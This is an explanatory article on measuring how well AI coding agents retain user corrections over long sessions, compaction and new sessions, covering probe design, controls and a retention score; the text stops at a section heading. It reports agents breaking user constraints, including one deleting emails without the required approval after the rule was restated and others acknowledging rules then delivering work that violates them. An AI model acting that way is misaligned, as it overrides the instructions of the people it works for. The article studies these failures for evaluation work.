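# Measuring whether AI agents retain user corrections over long tasks and across sessions

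## What a correction is and how an agent can lose it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, editing files and exchanging messages with a user. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A correction is a message in which the user tells the agent that it did something wrong and how to act from then on. Corrections are routine in coding work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al., 2026) found that people who meticulously correct the agent's output were the most common type of user. Correction retention is the degree to which an agent still acts on a correction after a delay, without a reminder.

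### One correction in a coding project

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a date picker to a web application, and the agent runs `npm install` to fetch a library. The npm command is an obvious choice because it comes with the widely used Node.js platform. But this project uses an alternative called pnpm, and running npm leaves a stray file beside the project's own record of its libraries. The developer writes, "Don't use npm here, use pnpm." The agent apologises, deletes the stray file and repeats the installation with pnpm. Nobody can tell whether the agent will retain the correction until the next time it needs a library.

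At first, the correction is a line of text in the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, distinct from the model's training data. The window also holds the system's instructions, the files the agent has read, the output of its commands and its own replies. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models accept up to 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent that reads files and runs tests for hours can fill even a window of that size.

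Before the window overflows, the software around the model compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the agent can continue. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. Let *H* be the history, ℓ(*H*) its length in tokens, *L* the model's limit and α the fraction of the limit at which compaction starts. Once ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*, a compactor *C* produces a shorter text *C*(*H*), which the model uses in place of *H* from then on. If *C* leaves out the line about pnpm, the model no longer has it, even though the full transcript may still be on the developer's disk.

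The next morning the developer opens a new session. A session is one continuous conversation or run, and a new one starts without the earlier conversation in its context window. The correction can carry over only through persistent memory, meaning notes or records stored outside the context window that the software makes available in later sessions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two forms of persistent memory. Users write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes, based partly on the user's corrections.

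### Where the correction can fail

The agent must first recognise the message as a correction, which is harder than the pnpm example suggests. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, point out that corrections can look like casual remarks, such as "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". Corrections can also lack the detail an agent needs to act on them, as participants' comments frequently did in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents. Evidence that the agent understood comes from its immediate reply, its repair and, best of all, which package manager it uses if the task calls for a second library a moment later. If it removes the stray file but then runs npm again, it never took up the rule, so its failures the next day are not evidence of forgetting.

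While the session continues, the correction stays in the context window, and a tester can confirm this from a log of the text sent to the model. The correction's influence may still weaken. Anthropic's engineers use the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the window fills. They attribute it partly to the architecture, in which *n* tokens form *n*² pairwise relationships, and partly to training data, which contains more short sequences than long ones. A tester can't see this weakening in a log, and has to ask the agent a question or watch what it does.

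A correction can also go missing immediately when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, another model instance with its own context window. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code starts without the conversation so far unless it is a "fork", which copies it. If a sub-agent that isn't a fork installs the next library, the line about pnpm reaches it only through the main agent's instructions or a file that the sub-agent reads.

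Compaction is more likely to lose a correction because, as Wang and colleagues note, compactors prioritise objectives, working state and next steps. A summary may record that the date picker is half finished but omit how the developer wants libraries installed. The agent then keeps working with no visible sign that anything is wrong. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) separates instructions about what to build from instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, and adds that in real sessions much of what users ask for exists only in the context. An agent can often reconstruct a lost feature requirement from half-written code, but it is less likely to recover an objection that the user typed once.

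How much compaction removes depends on settings that testers should report. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the most recent turns word for word and replace the prompt that produces the summary. Claude Code re-reads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder after each compaction, so a rule in that file comes back intact, while the same rule typed into the conversation may not. If the summary is plain text, a tester can search it for the correction. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item, which it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a tester can judge what survived only from the agent's later answers and actions.

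Writing a correction to persistent memory is a separate step that may never happen. Claude Code does not save something from every session, because it estimates whether information would be useful in a future conversation and skips what it could derive from the code. The pnpm rule is a borderline case because the project's files already imply it, yet Anthropic gives almost the same rule as an example of what the agent saves when a user asks it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the memory feature in Codex, the company's coding agent, is off by default, skips short sessions, and writes notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while. A tester who opens a new session one minute after the correction could therefore find no note and wrongly conclude that the agent had judged the correction unimportant. Both products keep their notes in local files,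 so the tester can open them to check what was saved.

A note saved on disk has no effect until it is loaded back into the context window. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever limit comes first. More detailed notes stay on disk until the agent opens them. Other systems search their memory for text that resembles the current request. Vahdat and Vaezipoor explain that this works poorly for corrections because a rule about currency symbols doesn't resemble a question about a company called Beta Inc., even though the rule should govern the answer. Similarly, a request to "build the settings page" doesn't resemble a note about pnpm. A tester can detect this kind of loss from a record of which notes entered the window and when, which Claude Code can produce for its instruction files.

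Even with the note in view, the agent must judge whether it applies. "Here" could mean this repository, one folder of it, or everything this developer works on. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *TellOnce* that some corrections express general expectations while others hold only for a particular project or situation. If the developer's next project uses npm, insisting on pnpm is over-application, which means following a correction in a case it was not meant to cover. Any reasoning the agent writes out offers a hint about this judgement, but a pair of test cases, one inside the intended scope and one outside it, gives firmer evidence.

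Last, the agent has to act. This is the easiest stage to observe, because the command log shows whether the agent ran npm or pnpm. An agent can fail here even if every earlier stage succeeded, which Zhou and colleagues call an "access–compliance gap". Anthropic describes both kinds of Claude Code memory as context, not enforced configuration. A user who wants certainty can add a script, which Anthropic calls a hook, to block the npm command. The log will then show perfect behaviour, but because of the script rather than the agent.

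Researchers divide this chain in different ways. *EvalMem* (2026) sorts failures by whether the system did not store the relevant fact, did not retrieve it or did not use it. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) find the weak stage by first giving the agent a perfect retriever that searches its own notes, then giving it the original passages from the history. If the perfect retriever fixes the failure, the problem was retrieval. If only the original passages fix it, the notes were missing necessary information. If neither does, the problem is how the model uses what it reads. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) adds a check on comprehension. In its example, an agent has access to information about a user's pollen allergy but recommends a picnic in an open field. The test first supplies the conversation passage that mentions the allergy, then a bare statement of it. An agent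 that succeeds only with the bare statement could not extract the preference from the passage.

None of the three has a separate stage for judging scope. This is a gap for corrections, because Vahdat and Vaezipoor call storing a correction trivial and say the hard problem is knowing when, how and whether to apply it.

### Corrections, facts and standing instructions

Much of the research relevant to correction retention uses facts, or rules the user set before anything went wrong, instead of corrections.

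Zhou and colleagues distinguish facts about the user from feedback, which specifies how the agent should behave differently in future. A fact such as "I work on the payments team" prescribes no particular behaviour, and a tester can check whether the agent has kept it by asking. Claude Code divides its notes in the same way, with one type for the user's role, expertise and working preferences and another, called "feedback", for corrections and for approaches the user has confirmed.

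A changed fact replaces one value with another, as when a project moves from version 20 of Node.js to version 22. An agent typically fails by answering with the old value, which Zhu and colleagues count as a form of memory "aging". The old value was once right, whereas the behaviour that a correction targets was wrong when it happened. Corrections do resemble changed facts when users revise them, because only the latest version should then count.

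Standing instructions, which are rules meant to hold for the rest of a task or longer whether or not the agent has yet broken them, come much closer to corrections. Wang and colleagues define nearly the same thing as a "side constraint", a requirement or preference from the user about how a system carries out a task. It applies to later relevant responses or actions until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the goal of the task intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. In their example, a user wants the agent to email Sarah about a delay and to show every draft before sending from now on. The goal is to tell Sarah about the delay, and the constraint of showing drafts also applies to later emails. Their definition covers only a single session, but many corrections should last longer.

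Once the developer has typed "use pnpm", the rule is a standing instruction. It differs from other standing instructions because it responds to something the agent did, so a result for standing instructions may not hold for corrections.

A correction follows a visible error, so the context window contains the wrong command, the complaint and the repair. This may help, because it ties the rule to a concrete case, but it may also hurt, because the window now includes an example of the wrong behaviour. A summary can also record the episode as closed ("removed stray file") and drop the rule for the future. A test that states the rule in its opening message does not measure either effect.

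Users also leave the scope of a correction unstated more often than a test designer would. Wang and colleagues write one version of each constraint that opens with "For the rest of this session" and another that leaves the duration implicit. A developer annoyed by a stray file is likely to write the implicit kind, so tests with explicit wording may overstate how well agents retain ordinary corrections.

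Corrections also go against the agent's default behaviour, whereas some standing instructions ask for what a capable model would mostly do anyway. An agent can score well on those instructions without retaining them. When an agent loses a correction, it tends to return to its default and produce a recurrence, a new instance of an error the user has already corrected. Even when the correction is still in the agent's context, the default may compete with it. Scores on standing instructions are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well an agent retains corrections, though only a test with real corrections could show by how much.

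### Recall, compliance and the three delays

Recall means that the agent can state the correction or has it available in its context. Compliance means that its actions or output follow the correction. An agent shows recall if it answers "pnpm" when the developer asks the next morning which package manager to use, and compliance if it installs the next library with pnpm. Agents can recall a rule and still break it. They can also comply without recall. For example, an agent with no memory of the correction may open the repository, notice the project's pnpm files and choose the right command. This serves the developer just as well, even though the correction didn't affect the agent's choice.

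Researchers study retention over three kinds of delay. The mildest is more steps in the same session. The correction stays in the context window while other text accumulates around it, so a failure here cannot be due to deletion. The second is compaction, which may change or drop the correction's wording and can happen several times in a long task. The third is a new session, which removes the conversation. Retention then depends on what persistent memory recorded and on whether the agent finds the correction and recognizes that it applies.

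These delays are easy to mix up. Claude Code can resume an old session with its history attached, so a tester who does this the next day is still testing more steps in one session. Automatic compaction can also start during a long run meant to test only distance, so the tester has to check the log for compaction before attributing a failure to distance.

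## How a delayed-probe test is built

A delayed probe is a situation, placed some time after a correction, in which following the correction and ignoring it lead to visibly different behaviour. In the date-picker project, it could be the next request that needs a new library. Psychologists use similar tests to study prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment while busy with something else. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts one of their methods, Virtual Week, for AI agents. The agent works through a simulated week, keeping up an ongoing activity while deciding whether any deferred task is due. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 65.1%. F1 falls both when an agent misses a task that is due and when it acts on one that isn't.

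To test a correction instead of a plan, the tester needs an error, a correction, some intervening work, a new opportunity to make the same error, and a way to score what the agent does.

### Choosing the error and correcting it

The error should be something the agent does by default. Otherwise, the agent could comply without having retained the correction. For their diagnostic test, Zhou and colleagues searched 32 very long transcripts of coding agents for corrections that the agent's behaviour had violated, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. They removed the user's preference from each task prompt. Even without any of the users' rules, the six models they tested satisfied 31.6% of the checks on average.

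A tester could keep an agent from inferring the pnpm rule by starting from a repository without pnpm's files, or could instead pick a correction that can't be inferred from the project, such as where to put temporary files.

Agents are hard to compare if each one is corrected on its own errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, points out that larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so each model would face a different set of test items. The study instead derives a fixed wrong action from the right one, for example by dropping a required argument, and shows every model the same item. In a retention test, however, this means the user may correct an agent for something it would never have done.

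In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected errors that ten open-weight models made during ordinary tasks, selected 129 of them, and had 12 models continue from the same points. The errors are natural and every model tested on a task faces the same ones, although most runs start from another model's history. An action that differs from the reference solution may be a valid alternative, so when selecting errors they reviewed doubtful cases to judge whether the action was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. A retention test needs the same check, because a complaint about reasonable behaviour is not really a correction.

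The wording of the correction matters too. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models bring up an earlier remark when it becomes relevant, such as when a user who put a cello in a taxi's trunk arrives at their destination. In one group of tasks, adding an explicit request for a reminder, without saying when it would be needed, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 57.4% to 100%. A tester who compares two delays should therefore word the correction identically in both. A simulated user (a language model or script that plays the user) can fit the complaint to what the agent just did, but its wording may then vary between runs. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of command-line agents, lets the timing of the user's messages depend on the agent's progress but fixes their key content in a script.

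### Filling the delay

The simplest way to create a delay is to script the user's messages. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents investigate a fictional server fault using tools that returned canned data. The agents read eight formatting rules in a policy file at the second turn, so the test measures retention of standing instructions, not corrections. After a few specific requests, the user only asked the agent to continue investigating until the probe, at a turn chosen in advance. Because the user's messages are the same every time, harder requests can't explain a difference between turn 5 and turn 25. But few real users would ask an agent to continue twenty times, and an agent with nothing new to investigate may produce unusually repetitive text.

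A test can also insert a rule into recorded conversations. Wang and colleagues join recordings to reach about 100,000 tokens, which makes a long delay easy to produce and repeat exactly. But the recorded agent never saw the rule, so its replies may break it repeatedly without the user objecting, which would rarely happen after a real correction.

Filling the delay with natural work avoids this problem. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents extend real software repositories through two to eight stages, keeping the files and conversation from one stage to the next. If a tester gave a correction at the first stage of such a task and probed for it at the last, ordinary development work would fill the delay. The tester would have less control over the delay's length, however, because it depends on how each agent works. An agent that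 reads whole files will reach the probe with far more text in its context window than one that searches for a few lines. Testers should therefore report the delay in both steps and tokens.

Any kind of work that fills the delay can contain reminders. In some of the coding sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent restated a constraint while working, long after the user's message. One of Gamage's rules required every response to begin with "STATUS:", so each compliant reply added another example to the history. An agent that repeats the pnpm rule in its plans may be using a good strategy, but the tester should then measure the delay from the last repetition. A tester can search the log for the rule and avoid having the agent install other libraries during the delay.

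### Creating an occasion for the error

The most direct probe asks the agent for the rule, for example, "Which package manager does this project use?" This tests recall, and the question itself prompts the agent to look for the answer. Zhang and colleagues ended identical conversations with either a direct question about earlier information or a situation that called for using it without being asked. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of context. But as the conversations grew longer, the share of cases in which it used the same information unasked fell from over 90% to under 40%. GPT-4o is an old model and the test involved chat, not tool use, so the gap may be a different size in current agents.

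A multiple-choice question asks which of several options the agent would choose, such as installing the library with npm or with pnpm. It is easy to score, but it shows the agent the correct behaviour and reveals that the choice of package manager matters. With two options, guessing is also right half the time. Wang and colleagues tested six rules both as two-option questions and as requests that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, could answer freely or with a tool call. With no rule in the context, the model chose the compliant option in 43.3% of the questions but complied in only 27.8% of its free responses. When the full history included the rule, it complied in 66.0% of the questions and 73.4% of the free responses. Multiple choice therefore raised the baseline without making the rule easier to follow, so the measured gain from having the rule was 22.7 percentage points, about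 half the 45.6 points for free responses.

A free-output request, such as "Give me the command to add a charting library," offers no options, so the agent has to produce "pnpm" itself. But the request still isolates the one decision that the correction was about. A broader request makes that decision less obvious. At the end of the delay, Gamage asks for a detailed report on the server fault, a document that models would ordinarily format with headings, bullet points and code blocks. The policy file prohibited all of these, and the request doesn't mention them.

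In the fourth kind of probe, the occasion to apply the correction arises within a larger task. For example, the user asks for a chart on the settings page, and the agent discovers that it needs a library. This kind of probe comes closest to what the developer cares about, but the request can still remind the agent of the correction if the two share words. Most of Zhang and colleagues' later messages share no content words with the earlier remark, but nearly all of those in one group of tasks, about following rules, share some. With 100,000 tokens of context, accuracy stayed at about 90% for that group but fell substantially for groups with almost no overlap. The request for a chart should therefore avoid words such as "install" and "package". Liu and colleagues go further by showing each planned message to an agent that doesn't know the purpose of the test and rewriting any message that reveals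 it.

Unannounced occasions also have drawbacks. The agent may draw the chart without a library, and then the run provides no evidence either way. The result also depends on how much else the agent has to do. When Zhang and colleagues added a separate request to the message that created the occasion, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 36.7%. A tester who uses a small request right after the correction and a large one after the delay would mistake this effect for forgetting.

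### Scoring what the agent does

Scoring with a program is the cheapest and most repeatable method. The program can check a reply for bullet points, as Gamage's does, or a command log for npm. These checks still need care, because a search for "npm install" also matches "pnpm install".

Rules that a program can check may not be typical of corrections, though. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) also used only programs to score formatting rules, and found that compliance dropped by 2–21% when models had to solve another problem at the same time, but that prohibitions were almost unaffected. In Gamage's longer conversations, models broke prohibitions but mostly kept following requirements. Since these two tests of simple formatting rules had opposite results for prohibitions, neither is a safe guide to how well models retain a correction like "explain the trade-offs before you recommend something".

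A delayed-probe test needs to check the final files as well as the conversation, because an agent can respond well to a constraint in conversation and then deliver work that violates it. In RealCLI, Liu and colleagues tested fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models passed 98.8% of the scenarios in which users changed requirements one after another, but only 54.4% of those that tested whether earlier constraints still held. In 91.3% of these retention failures, the final files or other outputs broke the constraint. Where the researchers could also check the agent's communication in these cases, it passed every check 53.3% of the time.

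An error may also leave no trace in the final files. An agent that runs npm, notices the stray file this creates, deletes it and switches to pnpm leaves a clean project behind. To test a correction about how to work, the tester therefore also needs the command log. Completing the overall task doesn't show that the agent followed the correction either. Dokme and colleagues score the two separately because the original error remained in 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Some of those 40 runs left a duplicate payment in place.

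The checks need testing too. Feng and colleagues accept a check for a new feature only if it fails on a reference version of the software without the feature and passes once the feature is added. A tester can apply the same rule to a check for pnpm by confirming that it fails on a transcript that uses npm and passes on one that uses pnpm. Feng and colleagues also repeat earlier checks as the work continues. Across 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed one check failed a later one.

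Some corrections leave no fixed trace in a log or file, so the tester has to use another language model as a judge. Judges are most reliable when the question is narrow. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 only whether a summary still contained a particular rule. Its answers matched a human's on all 50 examples compared, and a second model's on 98.5% of 1,985 examples. The tester should hide from the judge whether a run included the correction.

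A judge or program also needs a way to mark a case as unclear. The automatic checks that Zhou and colleagues built into their system can return "satisfied", "violated", "not applicable" or "unknown", and insufficient evidence does not count as compliance. How a tester treats unclear cases can change the result considerably. In one of Wang and colleagues' conditions, compliance was 31.8% when unclear cases were excluded, but ranged from 27.3% to 41.3% depending on how they were counted.

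### Probing a saved copy

If a tester probes the same run after 50, 100 and 200 steps to find out when a correction stops working, the second and third results reflect the combined effect of the correction and all earlier probes. If the agent uses pnpm at step 50, its context window then contains a recent example of the right command, which makes success at step 100 more likely. If it uses npm and nobody objects, the window contains an example of the wrong command instead. Even a question that the agent answers correctly brings the rule back into recent text.

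*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called snapshot-then-probe to test an agent without affecting its session. The researchers save the conversation at a chosen step, add the probe only to a copy, record the response and discard the copy. The original session then continues without the probe. They used this method to probe one coding session of 9,643 agent steps at 12 points.

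ContextEcho measures persona drift, not the retention of corrections. Persona drift here means a change in the manner of a model's replies after a long session. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences may name Python as its favourite programming language. A judging model rates each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully like the usual assistant. To separate the effect of the work from the effect of mere length, Ding and colleagues ask the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap at step *t* is then

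Δ(*t*) = mean rating after filler − mean rating after the real session.

On questions about the model's role as a coding assistant, 17 of the 23 models in the main comparison had a gap of at least 0.30. The drift appeared early rather than building steadily, and compaction barely changed it on average. In a later extension to newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, close to zero for GPT-6 and in between for Claude Fable 5.1.

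The size of these gaps depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues compared five judges on all 57 of their sessions, the average gap was positive for some judges and negative for others, though the judges agreed more on which models drifted most. The probes are also easy to recognize because they tell the agent to "set the coding task aside for a moment". The findings therefore don't show whether an agent would keep using pnpm, but the copying method works equally well for testing that.

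A copy of a coding agent for a retention test needs the project's files and any persistent memory as well as the conversation. Otherwise, a library that the agent installs during one probe will still be there for the next, or a note that it saves in one copy may appear in another. Dokme and colleagues restore both the history and the environment for every run, and verify the copy before the model acts.

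Copies also let a tester ask different questions about the same moment. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tests facts and decisions this way. It presents each question with an identical state, and the input never includes the other questions or their answers. In one copy, a tester could ask which package manager to use, and in a second, request the chart, so the question doesn't act as a reminder for the task.

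Gamage gets the same protection without saved states by running separate conversations for each depth, usually 30 for each combination of model, condition and depth. This takes more computing time, but the runs are independent. Twelve snapshots of one session share a history, so if the agent wrote the correction into its plan early on, all the later snapshots benefit. A tester who uses snapshots therefore needs several sessions as well. The section on distance from the correction covers the number of runs and the shape of the decline over time.

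### Control conditions and the normalised retention score

Suppose an agent complies in 60% of delayed probes. That is a poor result if it complies just as often without the correction, but a good one if nobody can get its compliance above 65%. The tester needs comparisons to tell these cases apart.

The no-correction control is the same test without the correction, and it measures how often the agent would behave as wanted anyway. If the tester deletes the user's complaint but leaves the repair with pnpm in the history, the agent can still copy the right command. Wang and colleagues could not calculate a baseline for real coding sessions because the agents had worked under the constraint from the start, and deleting the sentence that stated it did not remove its influence on everything that followed. A tester can avoid this problem by saving the state before the correction and continuing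 from there without it.

The tester also has to decide whether to keep the original error in the control's history. If it stays without a complaint, it may encourage the agent to run npm again. If the tester removes it, the two histories differ by more than the correction. *Feedback That Backfires* treats the presence of the failed attempt as a separate condition and keeps the rest of the history identical. Running both versions of the control would show whether the error's presence affects a given agent.

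An immediate probe, on a copy saved just after the repair, shows whether the agent took up the correction at all.

In the restated-correction condition, the agent does the same intervening work, and the user repeats the correction just before the probe. This estimates the best compliance attainable at that point. The immediate probe can't provide this estimate because it comes before the extra text and work, which may make any instruction harder to follow. Agents can still break a restated rule. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent that was supposed to wait for approval before deleting emails deleted some without it in 13 of 100 sessions in which the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule.

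Zhang and colleagues use similar comparisons to filter their tasks. They keep a task only if a leading model can solve it when shown the earlier remark and the later occasion together, and if the occasion alone does not produce the desired response. The model used for filtering may differ from the one under test, so each agent still needs its own controls.

With the controls in place, the tester can calculate a normalised retention score:

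*R* = (delayed − control) / (restated − control)

*R* is 0 if the agent complies no more often than without the correction, and 1 if it complies as often as when the user has just repeated it. Wang and colleagues use the same formula for compaction under the name "effective retention". The following figures are invented:

| Condition | What comes before the probe | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No-correction control | The intervening work, without a correction | 20% |
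| Immediate probe | The correction and repair | 88% |
| Delayed probe | The correction and repair, then the intervening work | 60% |
| Restated correction | The same as for the delayed probe, then the correction again | 90% |

Here *R* = (60 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 40/70, or about 0.57. The delayed correction produced 57% of the improvement that a fresh one would have produced. This does not mean the agent remembered 57% of its corrections. Judging by the immediate probe, the agent had taken up the correction almost fully, so most of the shortfall arose during the delay.

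*R* doesn't penalise an agent for applying a correction too broadly, so the tester also needs probes outside the correction's scope. Zhang and colleagues include cases where the user has already dealt with the problem or the rule no longer calls for a warning. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave a warning in 98.2% of the basic cases that needed one, but correctly gave no warning in only 43.9% of those that didn't.

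The score is negative if the agent complies less often after the delay than without the correction, and above 1 if it complies more often after the delay than when the correction is restated. Wang and colleagues got a score of 1.005 on one dataset, where compliance was 96.3% and the assumed upper bound was 96.0%. A result like this is usually due to chance or a slight difference in how the rule was presented.

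*R* becomes unstable when the control and restated conditions have similar compliance rates, because the formula then divides by a small number. In another invented example, the agent complies in 85% of control runs and 90% of restated runs, with 100 independent runs per condition. If it complies in 86 delayed runs, *R* is 0.2, which looks like forgetting. If it complies in 89, *R* is 0.8, which looks like good retention. The standard error of the five-point gap between the control and restated conditions is almost five points, so the true gap could easily be zero, which would leave *R* undefined. More runs would help, but it is usually better to choose an error that the agent makes more often by default. Testers should also publish the three compliance rates next to *R* to show the size of the gap.

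## Telling failure to remember from failure to comply

A tester who finds a retention score of 0.57 knows that the agent follows the correction less often after a delay, but not why. If the agent in the date-picker project runs npm the next morning, the note about pnpm may never have reached the context window, or it may have been there and had no effect. The developer finds the same stray file in both cases. A better memory system would help only if the note was missing.

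Testers can look for the cause by repeating the probe with one change, such as putting the note into the context window by hand.

### Was the correction in view?

The easiest check is to read the text that the model received. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of whether personal agents remember how a user likes to interact, includes a case that resembles a correction. A user objected after an agent sent an unprompted reminder. Later, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide how readily to contact this user. All four memory systems tested had stored the objection, but only the one that keeps its memories in files showed it to the agent. With that system, the agent chose the low setting the user wanted. A simple retrieval system returned the old reminder without the objection, so the agent had no sign that the reminder was unwanted. A tester who searched only the stores would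 have concluded that all four systems had remembered.

Text can also be in an agent's context without affecting what the agent does. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether personal agents distinguish instructions that a user has accepted from suggestions the user never acknowledged. In one case, the relevant memories were in the store but not among the five that the system retrieved, and all four agents behaved the same whether or not the user had accepted the instruction. In another, the agents had the complete conversation and still sent a report without asking for confirmation. When the researchers removed the user's earlier reply and retested three of the agents, their behaviour didn't change, which shows that the reply was not influencing those agents even when they could read it.

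### Five ways of supplying the same corrections

Zhou and colleagues compared several levels of access using real corrections. They used 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each, from about two months of one person's daily work with coding agents. From these they extracted 142 correction-conflict records, each pairing a correction with agent behaviour that violated it.

The 19 test tasks each cover a different preference that had repeatedly caused friction, and an agent could attempt each task without the original transcript. One author labelled the 29 checks, which cover cleanup, workflow and style, and a second author audited them. The other 123 records supplied the agents' memory, so no task contributed its own correction to that memory. In a typical case, the user had complained that the agent left debug files behind again, and the check tested whether the agent removed such files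 in a new task.

Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts notes from past conversations and retrieves those that resemble the current request.

| Condition | What the agent had besides the task | Mean compliance | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Nothing | 31.6% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Up to five retrieved notes, from a store of 121 | 42.5% | 16% |
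| All rules | All 29 rules, written as plain instructions | 55.0% | 34% |
| Relevant rules | Only the rules selected for the task | 54.0% | 33% |
| Compiled rules | The same preferences with a stated scope and criteria, plus checks during execution | 70.1% | 56% |

The last column is the improvement over the no-rules condition divided by the largest improvement possible. For all rules, it is

(55.0 − 31.6) / (100 − 31.6) = 23.4 / 68.4 ≈ 34%.

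Unlike the normalised retention score, this calculation uses perfect compliance as its upper limit, because the diagnostic had no restated-correction condition.

Comparing agents given no rules with agents given every rule isolates the effect of having the rules in view. With every rule supplied, storage and retrieval can't fail, yet the agents still failed 45.0% of the checks. With Mem0, they failed 57.5%. Supplying the rules directly therefore removed only 12.5 percentage points, or about a fifth of the failures, so for this user's preferences, most failures were not caused by storage or retrieval.

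The gap between Mem0 and all rules doesn't measure retrieval alone, because the two also word corrections differently. In the researchers' paraphrased example, the Mem0 note describes the user as preferring cleanup before a task ends, while the written rule tells the agent to remove temporary files before stopping. An agent might follow an instruction more readily than a description. A tester could separate the two effects by placing the right Mem0 note in the context every time. The gap would close if retrieval caused it and persist if the wording did.

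Comparing agents given all the rules with agents given only the relevant ones tests whether the other rules distracted them. The difference was one point, or about two judgements if each model attempted each task once, so there is no sign of distraction. But 29 rules is a short list, and the selection step may have occasionally dropped a useful rule, which would hide a small benefit of giving agents fewer rules.

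Moving from relevant to compiled rules raised compliance by 16.1 points, the largest gain from any change in how the agents received the preferences. But the move also gave the rules an explicit scope and criteria, and added a checker that examined the agent's behaviour while it worked. An agent that leaves debug files behind and deletes them after the checker flags them has been reminded, so the 70.1% measures memory and enforcement together. Running the compiled rules with the checker switched off would show how much of the gain came from the wording. Zhou and colleagues do compare rules as text with the full system in a later experiment, in which agents learn from corrections before the researchers freeze the agents' memory.

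When agents still failed with the rules in view, some had acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then delivered work that broke it. Others treated the preference as secondary to finishing the task. Repeating the rule just before the probe should help an agent that read it at the start and lost track of it, but may not help one that considers the rule unimportant. All the percentages reflect one person's preferences, and another user's corrections could be much easier or harder to follow.

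### Holding the right fact and not using it

The five conditions show average compliance but not whether the agent had the right note in a particular run. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, checked this run by run for agents that issue refunds, change server settings and arrange meetings. In one session, a user establishes a fact, such as an agreed partial refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In the hardest tasks, the user revises the fact in another session. The agent must act on the latest value in a later session, where it can't find that value in the request or through its tools. Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded on these tasks, which confirms that it couldn't get the values any other way.

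A program searches the agent's tool calls for the needed values. The ignore rate is

1 − (runs in which the agent used every needed value) / (runs in which its memory text contained them all).

For revised facts, a system that retrieves notes by similarity of meaning showed the agent the right value in 55 runs, and the agent acted on it in 30. The ignore rate was 25/55, or 0.45, compared with 0.53 for a cruder system that matched keywords. Better retrieval barely changed the rate, as one would expect, since this failure happens after retrieval.

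The label "ignore" covers several different behaviors. The retrieved text often contained both the old and the new value, with nothing to show which was current. Some agents chose the old value, some averaged the two, and some asked the user, which is sensible when two refund amounts conflict. When a language model instead rewrote a summary after every session, the old value tended to disappear, and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 70–100% of the tasks with revised facts. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, showed a similar pattern in a smaller customer-support test, succeeding on 75% of tasks with retrieval and all of them with summaries.

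Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how an outdated statement in the prompt affects accuracy. They used 74 questions about a numbered list of facts in which a later statement replaced an earlier one. In one version, the model saw the new statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, they swapped one unrelated statement for the old one, which kept the amount of text almost the same. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. With the old statement present, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 wrong answers, the model gave the old value. The perfect scores without the old statement show that both models could read and apply the new one.

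The old values were often true, while the new ones were invented. For example, one list attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, its actual author, and later to Thomas Kyd. So the experiment can't show whether the models favoured the old statement because it was still in the context or because it matched their training. Corrections usually involve both influences, because the error is in the history and is also what the agent does by default.

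Results from small models answering trivia questions are weak evidence of how large this effect is in current coding agents, but the same design can be used to test those agents. A tester could run the pnpm probe on two copies of the session that both contain the user's correction. One copy would also contain the npm command and its output, and the other would have an unrelated command of the same length instead. Lower compliance in the copy with npm would mean that the record of the error makes the agent less likely to follow the correction. This test works only if the correction makes sense without the error, as "use pnpm in this project" does.

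### Replacing a stored lesson with nonsense

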